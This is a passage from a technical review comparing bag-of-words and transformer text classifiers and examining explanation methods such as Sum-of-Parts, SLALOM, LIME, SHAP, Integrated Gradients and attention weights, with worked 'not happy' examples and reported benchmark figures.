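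Scherp and colleagues found that BERT was slightly more accurate than the SVM at classifying topics and much more accurate at classifying sentiment. BERT was 98.0% accurate on news in eight categories and the SVM 97.5%. On posts from 20 discussion groups, BERT reached 87.2% and the SVM 83.4%, and on medical abstracts 71.5% and 69.3%. On the film-review sentences, BERT reached 86.6% and the SVM 77.4%. DeBERTa, a later network of the same family, beat the SVM by more than six points on the abstracts and more than twelve on the reviews.

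Tuning can change accuracy by as much as these gaps. On the medical abstracts, Scherp and colleagues found a published result for BERT as low as 60.5%, while their own best run reached 73.5%. Linear models also vary, with a published logistic regression scoring 61.1% on the abstracts, six points below an SVM that also used only single words.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent comparison is Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*. They trained twelve classifiers on 22 datasets, including logistic regression, RoBERTa (a BERT with longer pretraining on more text) and Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters that they fine-tuned for each task. Eight of the datasets show the range of their results, in macro-F1:

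| Dataset and task | Terms per text | Logistic regression | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOS-5736, field of a research paper | 201 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups, discussion group | 96 | 89.4 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| MEDLINE, medical topic | 77 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| AG News, news topic | 37 | 91.5 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| Yelp reviews, sentiment | 132 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| WebKB, type of university web page | 209 | 71.4 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
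| SST-2, sentiment of film-review excerpts | 19 | 79.1 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| TREC, type of answer a question asks for | 10 | 68.7 | 95.5 | 96.1 |

Leaving aside three very large datasets, RoBERTa's average lead over logistic regression was 6 points on topics and 12 on sentiment. The size of the lead tracked text length more closely than the kind of task. RoBERTa led by at least 8 points on all nine datasets with fewer than 30 terms per text. On the thirteen with longer texts, it led by less than 6 points or was behind, except on WebKB.

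Length probably matters because a long text offers many clues. If the classifier has no weight for one informative word, others make up for it. In a sentence of 19 words, one adjective may decide the sentiment, and a bag-of-words classifier has no weight for that adjective if it was not in the training data. A pretrained network has usually learned the word from other text. The experiment also favoured the linear classifiers on long texts, because Cunha and colleagues cut the networks' input at 256 tokens.

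The gap also depends on which network represents the state of the art. On the thirteen datasets with longer texts, the median lead over logistic regression was 2.7 points for RoBERTa and 5.7 for Llama 3.1. Part of Llama's lead may come from pretraining on text that included these public datasets.

More training data doesn't reliably close the gap. RoBERTa led by 5 points when trained on 335,018 Yelp reviews to predict star ratings, and by 2 points with 860,424 medical texts. Extra examples can add words the classifier hadn't seen, but a sum of single-word scores still ignores word order. A fair comparison also requires comparable training data. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers were right on 89.9% of the items from six tasks and a fine-tuned network on 84.2%. But each TF-IDF classifier had trained on examples of its own task, while the network had trained on one general set that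 included no examples of one of the tasks.

Some labels depend almost entirely on vocabulary. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested whether the internal states of 22 language models reveal how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. A TF-IDF classifier using the words of the claim predicted the evidence grade better than the internal states did, and adding those states did not improve the prediction for any of the 22 models. The comparison did not include a network fine-tuned for the task. Zainab and colleagues did fine-tune networks on the cleaned diplomatic cables, where logistic regression scored 86.3%, slightly above RoBERTa's 85.9% and about three points below BERT's 89.1%.

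Negation and irony, however, are difficult for classifiers that add up word scores. On IMDB, Shanto and colleagues measured 88.9% for logistic regression, 89.6% for an SVM and 93.0% for RoBERTa, which read only the first 128 tokens of each review. Marking negation raised F1 by three to four points for the linear classifiers but only one to two for the transformers, which already take context into account. Neither kind of classifier solved the problem. The error rate was 7.9% on ordinary reviews, 16.8% on those with complex negation and 18.9% on sarcastic ones.

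### Performance on a different kind of text

Test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts. When they don't, the accuracy gap between classifiers that add up word scores and transformers can change. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) presents a Polish safety classifier that detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. On texts like those in training, logistic regression reached a macro-F1 of 0.868 and the fine-tuned transformer 0.911. On 520 prompts that try to make a chatbot produce harmful content, logistic regression fell to 0.462 and the transformer to 0.496.

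Górski and colleagues conclude that the task depends largely on vocabulary when the text is familiar, and that the transformer's advantage on the new prompts is modest. The size of that advantage is uncertain because some categories have very few positive examples among the prompts. It was much larger in micro-F1, where the logistic regression scored 0.642 and the transformer 0.778. The logistic regression used fragments of three to five letters as well as words and word pairs. Fragments help with Polish word endings and misspellings, but they make the explanation harder to read because a reader has to add up many fragment scores to get the score for one word.

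Verma found the opposite pattern on news. DistilBERT beat the best linear classifier on articles like those in training, with an F1 of 0.999 against 0.991. Verma then trained both on some news topics and tested them on others. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, fell by 12.9 points for DistilBERT and 5.2 for the linear classifier. Logistic regression, another linear classifier, lost 9.7. Verma attributes DistilBERT's larger drop to its having learned the publishers' styles more thoroughly. The problem did not show up in validation on articles from the training topics, where DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995.

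## What a sum of word scores cannot express

Better training or more data might close part of the accuracy gap between additive classifiers and transformers, but cannot close all of it, because no list of word scores can label certain sets of texts correctly. The shortest example involves negation.

### Four texts that no word scores can classify

Suppose a classifier has a constant b and fixed scores h for "happy", s for "sad" and n for "not". It labels a text positive if the logit is above zero and negative if it is below. To label four short texts correctly, it has to satisfy four inequalities:

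- "happy" is positive, so b + h > 0
- "not sad" is positive, so b + n + s > 0
- "sad" is negative, so b + s < 0
- "not happy" is negative, so b + n + h < 0

Adding the two inequalities for the positive texts gives 2b + n + h + s > 0. Adding the two for the negative texts gives 2b + n + h + s < 0. These can't both be true, so the classifier gets at least one of the four texts wrong, whatever its scores. A different threshold doesn't help, because moving the threshold has the same effect as changing b.

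The proof assumes that each word's score is fixed. The TF-IDF scaling from the previous section makes a word's score depend on the other words in the text, so contrived weights can classify all four texts correctly. But this works only if "happy" and "sad" have weights with the same sign, and no one would accept such weights as an explanation.

An additive classifier can label three of the four texts correctly. With b = 0 and scores of +1 for "happy", −1 for "sad" and −2 for "not", only "not sad" gets the wrong label. The loss in accuracy therefore depends on how common the rarest of the four texts is. If "not sad" made up 2% of a collection and the other three texts made up the rest, the best additive classifier would be 98% accurate. This is one reason why bag-of-words classifiers can do well on real reviews even though they cannot represent negation. Adding a separate score of +4 for the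 pair "not sad" would correct the remaining error.

### Right labels with the wrong outputs

An additive model can also assign the right labels and still be a poor description of a network. Take the network from the "not happy" example in the first section, where the interaction of the two words is −3.5. The additive model with the smallest squared error on its four texts has a constant of 0.875, a score of +0.25 for "happy" and a score of −2.25 for "not":

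| Words added | Network's logit | Best additive model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | +0.875 | +0.875 |
| "happy" | +2 | +1.125 | −0.875 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −1.375 | −0.875 |
| "not" and "happy" | −2 | −1.125 | +0.875 |

The additive model misses every output by 0.875, a quarter of the interaction. No other additive model has a smaller average absolute error. In any additive model, the logits for "none" and "both" have the same sum as the logits for the two single words. In the network, those sums are −2 and +1.5, so the four absolute errors must add up to at least 3.5, an average of 0.875.

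Yet the three texts that are not neutral keep their labels, so checking only the labels would not reveal that the model puts the probability of "positive" for "happy" at 0.75 instead of 0.88 and moves the neutral text from 0.50 to 0.71. Accuracy depends only on the labels, whereas fidelity is how closely a model reproduces a network's outputs, including mistaken ones. The inequalities above limit the accuracy of additive classifiers, and the interaction of −3.5 limits the fidelity of additive explanations.

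R² is a common measure of fidelity. It equals 1 if the model reproduces every output exactly, and 0 if the model does no better than always giving the network's average output. For the table above, R² is 0.63. The scores of +0.25 and −2.25 are the two words' Shapley values, the same averages that were added to the neutral text's logit of 0 in the first section. Without the constant of 0.875, these scores reproduce the outputs for the neutral text and "not happy" exactly but miss the output for each single word by 1.75, and R² falls to 0.25.

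### Scoring groups of words

If single words are too small a unit, a network could add up scores for groups of words. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study this idea for networks whose output has the form

f(x) = θ₁(x) · h(group 1) + … + θₘ(x) · h(group m)

For each group of words, a self-attributing network computes a value h from those words alone, then multiplies it by a weight θ that may depend on the whole text. The product is that group's contribution. If every group is a single word, the contributions are word scores, but the same word can have different scores in different texts.

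To judge the contributions, You and colleagues start from an empty text and insert some subset S of the words. The insertion error is the gap between the true change in output and the change that the contributions predict:

insertion error = | f\*(S) − f\*(empty text) − contributions of all groups that lie entirely within S |

Here f\* is the function the network is meant to reproduce. The total insertion error adds up the gaps for every possible subset. For "not happy", if each score is correct for its word alone, their sum differs from the logit for both words by 3.5. Other scores only redistribute this error among the subsets. Adding the pair as a third group removes the error, as a phrase score did in the previous section.

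You et al. prove a lower bound on the total error of single-word scores for functions with two overlapping interactions. For example, suppose a measure of distress rises by 1 if a text contains both "not" and "happy", and by another 1 if it contains both "not" and "calm". "Not" alone has no effect, so its score should be 0. "Happy" and "calm" without "not" have no effect either, so their scores should add up to 0. But the scores of all three words should add up to 2. The total error over all combinations of these words is therefore at least 2, and scores of 1 for "not" and 0 for the other two words reach that minimum. Giving a score of 1 to each of the two pairs, "not" with "happy" and "not" with "calm", produces no error.

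A general theorem covers any function that is a sum of m terms, each depending on one group of words. For such a function, at most m groups are enough for zero insertion error, and also for zero deletion error. Deletion error measures the difference between the contributions and the effect of removing words.

### How far the theorems reach

You and colleagues conclude that networks with single-word scores cannot perform well when words interact in this way, which is too strong if performance means accuracy. Their definition lets the weights depend on the whole text, and some designs, such as B-cos networks, do compute new word scores for every text. A network could therefore compute the right logit by any method, assign all of it to the first word and give every other word zero. It would label every text correctly, but its word scores would be useless. The bound applies to what the scores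 predict about partial texts.

Adding up errors over all subsets also makes the problem look larger than it is. A text of d different words has 2^d subsets, and You et al. conjecture that the total error grows exponentially with d, based on curves fitted to cases with at most 20 features. In their function with two overlapping interactions and 18 words, each interaction needs 12 of the words to be present. Even if every word gets a score of zero, the total insertion error is only 128. The average over the 262,144 subsets is less than 0.0005, because the function is zero for nearly all of them.

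A worthless explanation can also do well on the same measure. If the output is 1 when all the words are present and 0 otherwise, giving every word a score of zero produces a total insertion error of only 1, but that error falls on the full text, the one subset a reader wants explained. Deletion is a harder test for this function, because removing any word lowers the output to 0. With 18 words, the fitted curve implies an average deletion error of about 0.19 per subset, which is substantial for an output between 0 and 1.

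Any function of which words are present can be written as a sum of interactions within groups of words, so zero error is always possible with enough groups. But there may be almost as many interactions as subsets of the words, and the positive theorem doesn't guarantee that the list will be short enough to read or that training will find the right groups.

### The Sum-of-Parts method

You and colleagues' method turns an existing classifier into one that adds up group scores. For text, they start with a BERT that they have fine-tuned for the task, and proceed in three steps:

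1. A group generator reads the whole text and forms up to 20 groups. It uses attention to score the tokens and puts the top 20% into each group. A token is either in a group or out of it, so no trace of the other tokens gets through.
2. The fine-tuned BERT, which stays frozen, classifies each group with all other tokens blanked out. This gives one logit per group.
3. A group selector assigns each group a weight. It uses a function called sparsemax, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero and makes the rest add up to 1.

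The final logit is the weighted sum of the groups' logits. If three groups have logits of 2, 1 and −1 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. The generator and the selector learn only from the labels of the training texts, so nobody has to mark which words belong together.

The text experiment used MultiRC, a reading test in which the classifier gets a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. For comparison, You and colleagues took word scores from other methods and gave BERT only the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. FRESH takes its scores from BERT's attention weights. RISE, SHAP and LIME compute theirs by hiding parts of the text and measuring how the output changes.

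| Method | Error rate on MultiRC |
|---|---|
| BERT with the whole text | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 36.6% |
| RISE, top 20% of tokens | 36.6% |
| FRESH, top 20% of tokens | 38.6% |
| SHAP, top 20% of tokens | 45.5% |
| LIME, top 20% of tokens | 47.5% |

Sum-of-Parts lost about five points of accuracy against the unmodified BERT and tied with RISE. It led FRESH by two points, which is within the margins of error (about two points for Sum-of-Parts and four for FRESH). On ImageNet photographs it clearly beat the other explainable methods, but its error rate was 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the unmodified network. Using groups therefore reduced the accuracy lost to a built-in explanation but did not eliminate the loss.

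Some of that loss of accuracy may arise because the frozen BERT was trained on complete passages but is given fragments with four fifths of the tokens missing. You et al. reply that modern transformers work well when parts of the input are missing, but the study they cite tested image classifiers.

The weighted sum explains the last step exactly. It doesn't explain how two neural networks, the generator and the selector, chose the groups and weighted them. The generator reads the entire text first, so it could form a group that contains "happy" and leaves out "not". You et al. tested whether the choice of groups alone reveals the label, but only on images. On MultiRC, Sum-of-Parts had the best result of the twelve methods when they inserted the top-scored tokens first, and the worst when they deleted those tokens first. They attribute the poor deletion result to groups that compensate for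 one another, so the prediction survives the loss of the top tokens.

### Why transformers tend to average

While the theorems so far concern what single-word scores cannot do, *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer cannot compute a sum of word scores.

The attention weights with which a token draws on the tokens of the text always add up to 1, so it receives a weighted average of their information. Suppose a text consists of k copies of the word "perfect":

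1. All copies have the same representation, so each gets an attention weight of 1/k.
2. The average is k × (1/k) × v = v, where v is the information that a single copy passes on. It doesn't depend on k.
3. The next layer therefore receives the same input for one copy as for ten, and the argument repeats for every further layer.
4. The final logit is the same for every k.

An additive model with a score of 1.5 for "perfect" would output 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and so on as the word is repeated. The two models can agree only if the score is zero. The proof also covers models in which a word's score depends on its position, except those that ignore everything after the first word.

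Leemann and colleagues observed this behaviour in a real four-layer BERT. The next table compares its logits with a plain sum of scores for "perfect" and "worst", where each word's score is its logit on its own. The last column shows SLALOM, the explanation model they propose instead.

| Text | BERT | Sum of word scores | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
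| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −5.2 | −2.6 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

The proof leaves out two features of real transformers. One is position embeddings, which are numbers added to each token's representation to mark its place in the text. They make the copies of "perfect" differ from one another. Leemann and colleagues argue, without proving it, that this makes little difference, because a later layer would have to undo the averaging separately for every possible text, and a network of BERT's size could not handle that many texts.

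The proof's other omission is that it treats the special marker BERT places at the start of every text as an ordinary word. The marker provides a way around the capacity argument. Take the text "perfect good", with scores of 1.5 and 0.6. If the network spreads its attention evenly over the marker and the two words, it gets a third of the total score, 2.1/3 = 0.7. It can also record the marker's share of the attention, 1/3. Dividing 0.7 by 1/3 recovers the sum, 2.1. A later layer could approximate this division for all texts up to a given length without treating each one separately. In principle, a real transformer can therefore come close to an additive model.

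In practice, trained transformers did not learn to add up word scores. Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with fixed scores between −1.5 and +1.5, and drew each text's label according to the sum of its scores. They trained standard BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models, with position embeddings, on these texts and tested them on repetitions of "perfect". The logits stayed almost constant as the number of repetitions grew, while a simple network without attention came close to the correct line. Such repetitions are unusual inputs, since only one word in twenty of the training texts was "perfect". On ordinary texts of the same kind, the additive description was noticeably worse than SLALOM but still of some use. The best additive model predicted the logits of a two-layer BERT with a root mean squared error of about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for SLALOM.

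### Two numbers for each word

SLALOM stands for "softmax-linked additive log odds model". It gives each word a value v, which is the logit for a text consisting of that word alone, and an importance s, which determines how much the word counts next to others:

logit = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ, where αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

Suppose "perfect" has a value of 2.5 and an importance of 2, and "the" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of −1. The shares α are then 0.95 and 0.05, and the logit for "the perfect" is 2.41. Simply adding the values would give 3.0. In a film review that Leemann and colleagues analysed, "the" had a positive value, but its importance was so low that other words easily outweighed it.

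To measure fidelity, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from texts, used each explanation to predict the change in the logit, and compared the prediction with the real change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, which traces the output back through the network's layers. The additive methods had similar errors to one another, which suggests a common limit. However, the researchers had fitted this version of SLALOM to copies of the text with up to five tokens removed. These copies closely resemble the test texts, which may account for part of the gain. In tests that depend only on the ranking of the words, SLALOM did about as well as SHAP or worse.

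The two numbers can still help find faults. In a BERT trained on film reviews, Leemann and colleagues found that harmless words such as "somehow", "probably" and "surprised" had high importance and strongly negative values. With four small edits to a review, including adding such words, they changed its label from positive to negative without really changing its content.

SLALOM does not solve the problem of negation. Its formula divides by a sum of exponentials, which is always positive, so the sign of the logit depends only on the sum of e^s × v over the words. This is a sum of fixed word scores, so the proof about "happy" and "sad" applies to it. "Not" would need a negative value to make "not happy" negative and a positive value to make "not sad" positive. SLALOM also can't match the size of the network's score for "not happy", because an average of +2 for "happy" and −0.5 for "not" can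 never reach −2. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases or context. It corrects for the way transformers average, which is a different source of error from interactions between particular words.

### When an additive approximation is good enough

A network that is not additive across all texts may still be nearly additive across edited versions of one text. Explaining a single prediction requires only this weaker property, and how well it holds depends on how much of the text people intend to change.

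*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. The score for "never" is defensible, because hiding that word turns the prediction negative. But a reader who takes "fails" to be a word of praise will wrongly expect "the plot fails" to get a positive label. The scores describe small changes to this sentence, but they don't show that the effect of each word depends on the other.

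Kang and colleagues measured R² on copies of texts with random sets of words hidden. Their method, which scores interactions as well as single words, reproduced the network's outputs up to about 20% better than additive methods. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computing time. Its method runs the network on thousands of partly hidden copies of a text, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the most important interactions from the trees. The resulting interaction model was on average 15 to 25% more faithful than an additive model fitted to the same text. It kept improving as more copies were used, while the additive model levelled off. One test used a DistilBERT classifier on film reviews of 256 to 512 words.

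Butler and colleagues also cite a finding that SHAP's scores can have an R² below zero on this measure, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The test is severe because it hides about half of the words in a review at random. SHAP's scores must also add up to the output for the complete text, and in the "not happy" example, that requirement alone lowered R² from 0.63 to 0.25. A low R² on half-hidden reviews means that adding up the scores of fifty words is not a reliable way to predict the network's output without those words, though the scores may still be accurate for the removal of one or two.

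### Whether groups and paired numbers are still word scores

An explanation that includes interactions can be shorter than a list of word scores. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to explain a long film review, fewer than the review has words. But the terms overlap, so a reader has to look up several entries to understand one word. When a group of words was among the top terms, usually more than 80% of the smaller groups made by leaving out one word were too.

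The numbers are also harder to read than phrase scores. For the "not happy" example, the method would store a term of −0.875 for the pair. The program adds this term when both words are present or both are absent, and subtracts it when only one is present. The term makes all four outputs exact, but few readers would recognise it as the effect of saying "not happy".

Group scores are most like word scores when the groups are short phrases. A score of −3.5 for "not happy" is easy to understand and check. But in Sum-of-Parts, each group contains a fifth of the text, or 60 tokens in a 300-token passage, and the group's score doesn't show which tokens mattered. A reader who wants one number per word can divide each group's score among its words. Splitting the −3.5 equally gives "happy" +0.25 and "not" −2.25, the same scores as in the additive model that got every output wrong.

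SLALOM gives each word two fixed numbers, s and v, but neither is the word's effect in a given text. The share α times the value v comes closer, since these products add up exactly to SLALOM's logit, but removing a word also changes the shares of all the others. Adding "good" (value 1) to a text that consists only of "perfect" (value 2.5) lowers the logit, even though the value of "good" is positive. Leemann and colleagues also rank words by a single score, e^s × v. This score is positive for "good" in every text, so it has the wrong sign for the effect of adding "good" to "perfect".

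## Scoring words after a network has been trained

People who already have an accurate network can estimate word scores without retraining it, so its accuracy doesn't change. They run the network on altered copies of a text, or read numbers from inside it, and turn the results into one score per word. This takes extra computing time, and there is some doubt about what the scores mean.

The simplest procedure deletes one word at a time and records how far the logit falls. A text of 300 words takes 301 runs of the network, one for the full text and one for each deletion. In the "not happy" example, this gives the scores from the first section, −1.5 for "happy" and −4 for "not". Each score is exact for its own deletion, but together they add up to −5.5, although the two words lower the logit by only 2. Each score includes the whole interaction of −3.5, so adding the scores counts it twice. The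 better-known methods differ mainly in how they divide that interaction between the words.

### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain any classifier from its outputs alone. For text it has four steps:

1. The program makes copies of the text, 5,000 by default, and deletes random words from each. It first draws the number of different words to delete and then the words themselves. If a word occurs several times, all its occurrences go.
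2. The classifier computes its output f for every copy.
3. Each copy gets a weight of e^(−D²/2ν²), where D is 1 minus the square root of the share of words kept, and ν is a setting called the bandwidth. At the default of 0.25, a copy that keeps three quarters of the words has a weight of 0.87, and one that keeps a quarter has a weight of 0.14.
4. The program fits an additive model g to the copies by minimising the sum of weight × (f − g)². The model's weights are the word scores, and the user usually sees only the largest few.

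Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, the top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's reliance on header words was visible in a single explanation but not in the accuracy figure.

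Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that the correct word scores are known. They proved that for a linear classifier, LIME gives each word approximately the correct score, which is the word's weight times its TF-IDF value. They also found that a word's score can change sign with LIME's bandwidth, a setting that nobody has a principled way of choosing. In one review, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

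The "not happy" example shows how a word's score can change sign. Suppose the two words stand in a long text whose other words have no effect, and LIME works on the logit. If all copies count equally, LIME splits the interaction in half and gives "happy" +0.25 and "not" −2.25. The default bandwidth gives more weight to copies with few deletions, in which "happy" usually still has "not" beside it. "Happy" then gets about 64% of the interaction and scores roughly −0.2, while "not" scores −2.7. With a very small bandwidth, the scores approach −1.5 and −4, the same scores as deleting one word at a time would give. A reader who sees only the score for "happy" can't tell which of these effects it measures.

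LIME's scores also vary from run to run because the deletions are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty. Using more copies makes the scores steadier, but the number required by Mardaoui and Garreau's proof grows with the ninth power of the number of different words in the text. That number is a worst-case guarantee, and the scores often become stable with far fewer copies.

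### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. For text, the members are the words and the earnings are the logit. The score of word i in a text of n words is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S of other words of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the output for a text that contains only those words. The formula is equivalent to adding the words one by one in every possible order, noting how much the logit changes when word i arrives, and averaging. Two words have only two orders, which lead to the averages from the first section:

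| Order | Change from "happy" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "happy", then "not" | +2 | −4 |
| "not", then "happy" | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.25 | −2.25 |

The scores add up to −2, the difference between the full text and the neutral one. But "happy" scores only +0.25 because two large effects of opposite sign nearly cancel, which makes the word's influence look negligible.

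An invented second network makes the loss of information plain. It has no interaction at all. "Happy" always adds 0.25 and "not" always subtracts 2.25:

| Words added | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "happy" | +2 | +0.25 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −2.25 |
| "not" and "happy" | −2 | −2 |

Both networks have the same Shapley values, so nobody can tell the networks apart from these scores. Yet deleting "happy" from the text with both words raises the first network's logit by 1.5 and lowers the second's by 0.25.

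Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores and a constant add up to the output, absent words score zero, and a word's score doesn't fall if the network changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. The theorem is a good reason to prefer Shapley values among additive scores, but an additive score may still not answer a user's question, as the two networks above show.

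Exact Shapley values need one run for every subset of the words, which means about a million runs for 20 words and is out of the question for 300. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the weight of a copy that keeps k of n words is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. With ten words, a copy that keeps one word counts 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values from a sample of the subsets. A faster variant, the partition explainer, scores groups of tokens together. In Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, it needed only 86 altered copies for a text of 512 tokens.

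The formula also doesn't specify what a text "without" a word is. Lundberg and Lee average the output over the possible values of the missing words, but programs often replace them with a mask token instead. A review with half its words masked may be unlike anything in the training data, so its logit may depend more on how the network responds to unfamiliar input than on the remaining words.

### Integrated Gradients

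A gradient measures how fast the logit changes as the numbers that represent a word change slightly. Computing it takes one run forwards and one backwards through the network and covers all the words at once, but it needs access to the network's weights. It can also miss a word that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output to 0.

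Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the way from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for input i along the straight line from x′ to x

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which zeros represent every word. A word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers that represent it. The word scores should add up to the difference between the network's output for the text and its output for the baseline, so users can check them. If the sum is off by more than about 5%, users should take more steps along the line between the baseline and the text. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps sufficient for most networks, though a translation system needed up to 1,000. Poché and colleagues give a lower typical figure of 5 to 20 gradient computations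 for a gradient method, compared with 10 to 100 runs of the network for methods that delete words.

Sundararajan and colleagues used the method on a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need. Most of the top-scored words made sense, such as "how many" for a number. But the network also treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question because of a coincidence in its training data.

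Integrated Gradients has a weak point specific to text. Between the baseline and the actual words lie representations that belong to no word at all, and the scores depend on how the network behaves there. Let h and m run from 0 (baseline) to 1 (word present) for "happy" and "not", and compare two networks:

- The logit 2h − 0.5m − 3.5hm gives "happy" +0.25 and "not" −2.25, the same as the Shapley values.
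- The logit 2h − 0.5m − 3.5h²m gives "happy" −0.33 and "not" −1.67.

Both formulas produce the four logits of the "not happy" example, so the two networks give the same output for every text. But the score of "happy" is positive in one network and negative in the other.

The scores also depend on the baseline. Zhou and colleagues used a text containing only padding tokens, which their classifier gave an 11.7% probability of being positive. Every score therefore measured a change from a fairly confident "negative" prediction, which may have inflated the scores of words that favour "positive".

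Sundararajan and colleagues defended Integrated Gradients with axioms, as Lundberg and Lee did for their method. They proposed that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the one that takes a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. Axioms can't settle the choice between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, though. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero and the inputs are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan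 and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights cost nothing extra, because a transformer computes them anyway. The attention that token t receives is

αₜ = e^(q·kₜ/√d) / (sum of e^(q·kᵤ/√d) over all tokens u)

where q is a list of d numbers that belongs to the token doing the reading, kₜ is a similar list for token t, and q·kₜ measures how well the two match. For classification, the reader is usually the marker at the start of the text. BERT has 12 layers with 12 such mechanisms each, so someone who wants one score per word has to combine 144 sets of weights. Taking the average and taking the maximum can give quite different scores.

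Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute in *Attention is not Explanation*. They compared attention weights with gradients and with the effects of deleting single words. They also shuffled the weights, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), attention did not correlate consistently with either measure, and many alternative sets of weights produced similar outputs.

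Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the rest of the network and changed them freely for each text. A trained network computes these weights from its other parameters and may be unable to produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't refute the first. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights in trained text classifiers and took the middle position that attention predicts a word's importance, but noisily, and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

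Low correlation with other methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because those methods may be wrong too. *Order in the Court* (Neely et al., 2021) compared several kinds of explanation and concluded that agreement between them is not a sound test unless the right answer is known.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, avoided that problem by working out the mathematics of a network with one attention layer. In this network, token t adds αₜ × cₜ to the logit, where cₜ is the contribution of the token's content after the final layer. Attention is only the first factor. Take an invented text with three words:

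| Word | Attention α | Content c | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 |
| superb | 0.2 | +5 | +1.0 |

The attention weights rank "the" first, although it contributes nothing, and do not show that "dull" and "superb" have opposite effects. Lopardo and colleagues proved that for long texts LIME's score is approximately 1.5 × (αₜcₜ − the same product for the token that replaces a deleted word). LIME's score therefore depends on both αₜ and cₜ, as do gradients. In a review they analysed, attention ranked "popular" first, whereas every other method ranked another word first, and LIME correctly gave "questionable" a negative score.

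The proof covers only one layer, and later layers mix the tokens further. But attention weights are never negative in any transformer, so on their own they can't show whether a word pushes towards or away from a label. They can still be useful in combination with other measures. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) multiplies attention by gradients and by the difference between a token's representation and those in texts of other classes. For the review "It is very slow", this method gave "slow" the highest score for the negative label, while an earlier method of the same family missed it. The paper reports that removing the method's top-scored tokens lowered the predicted probability 1.3 times as much as removing those of the next best method. However, its program discards candidate scores that do badly on a very similar deletion test, which gives it an advantage in that comparison.

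### Disagreement on simple classifiers

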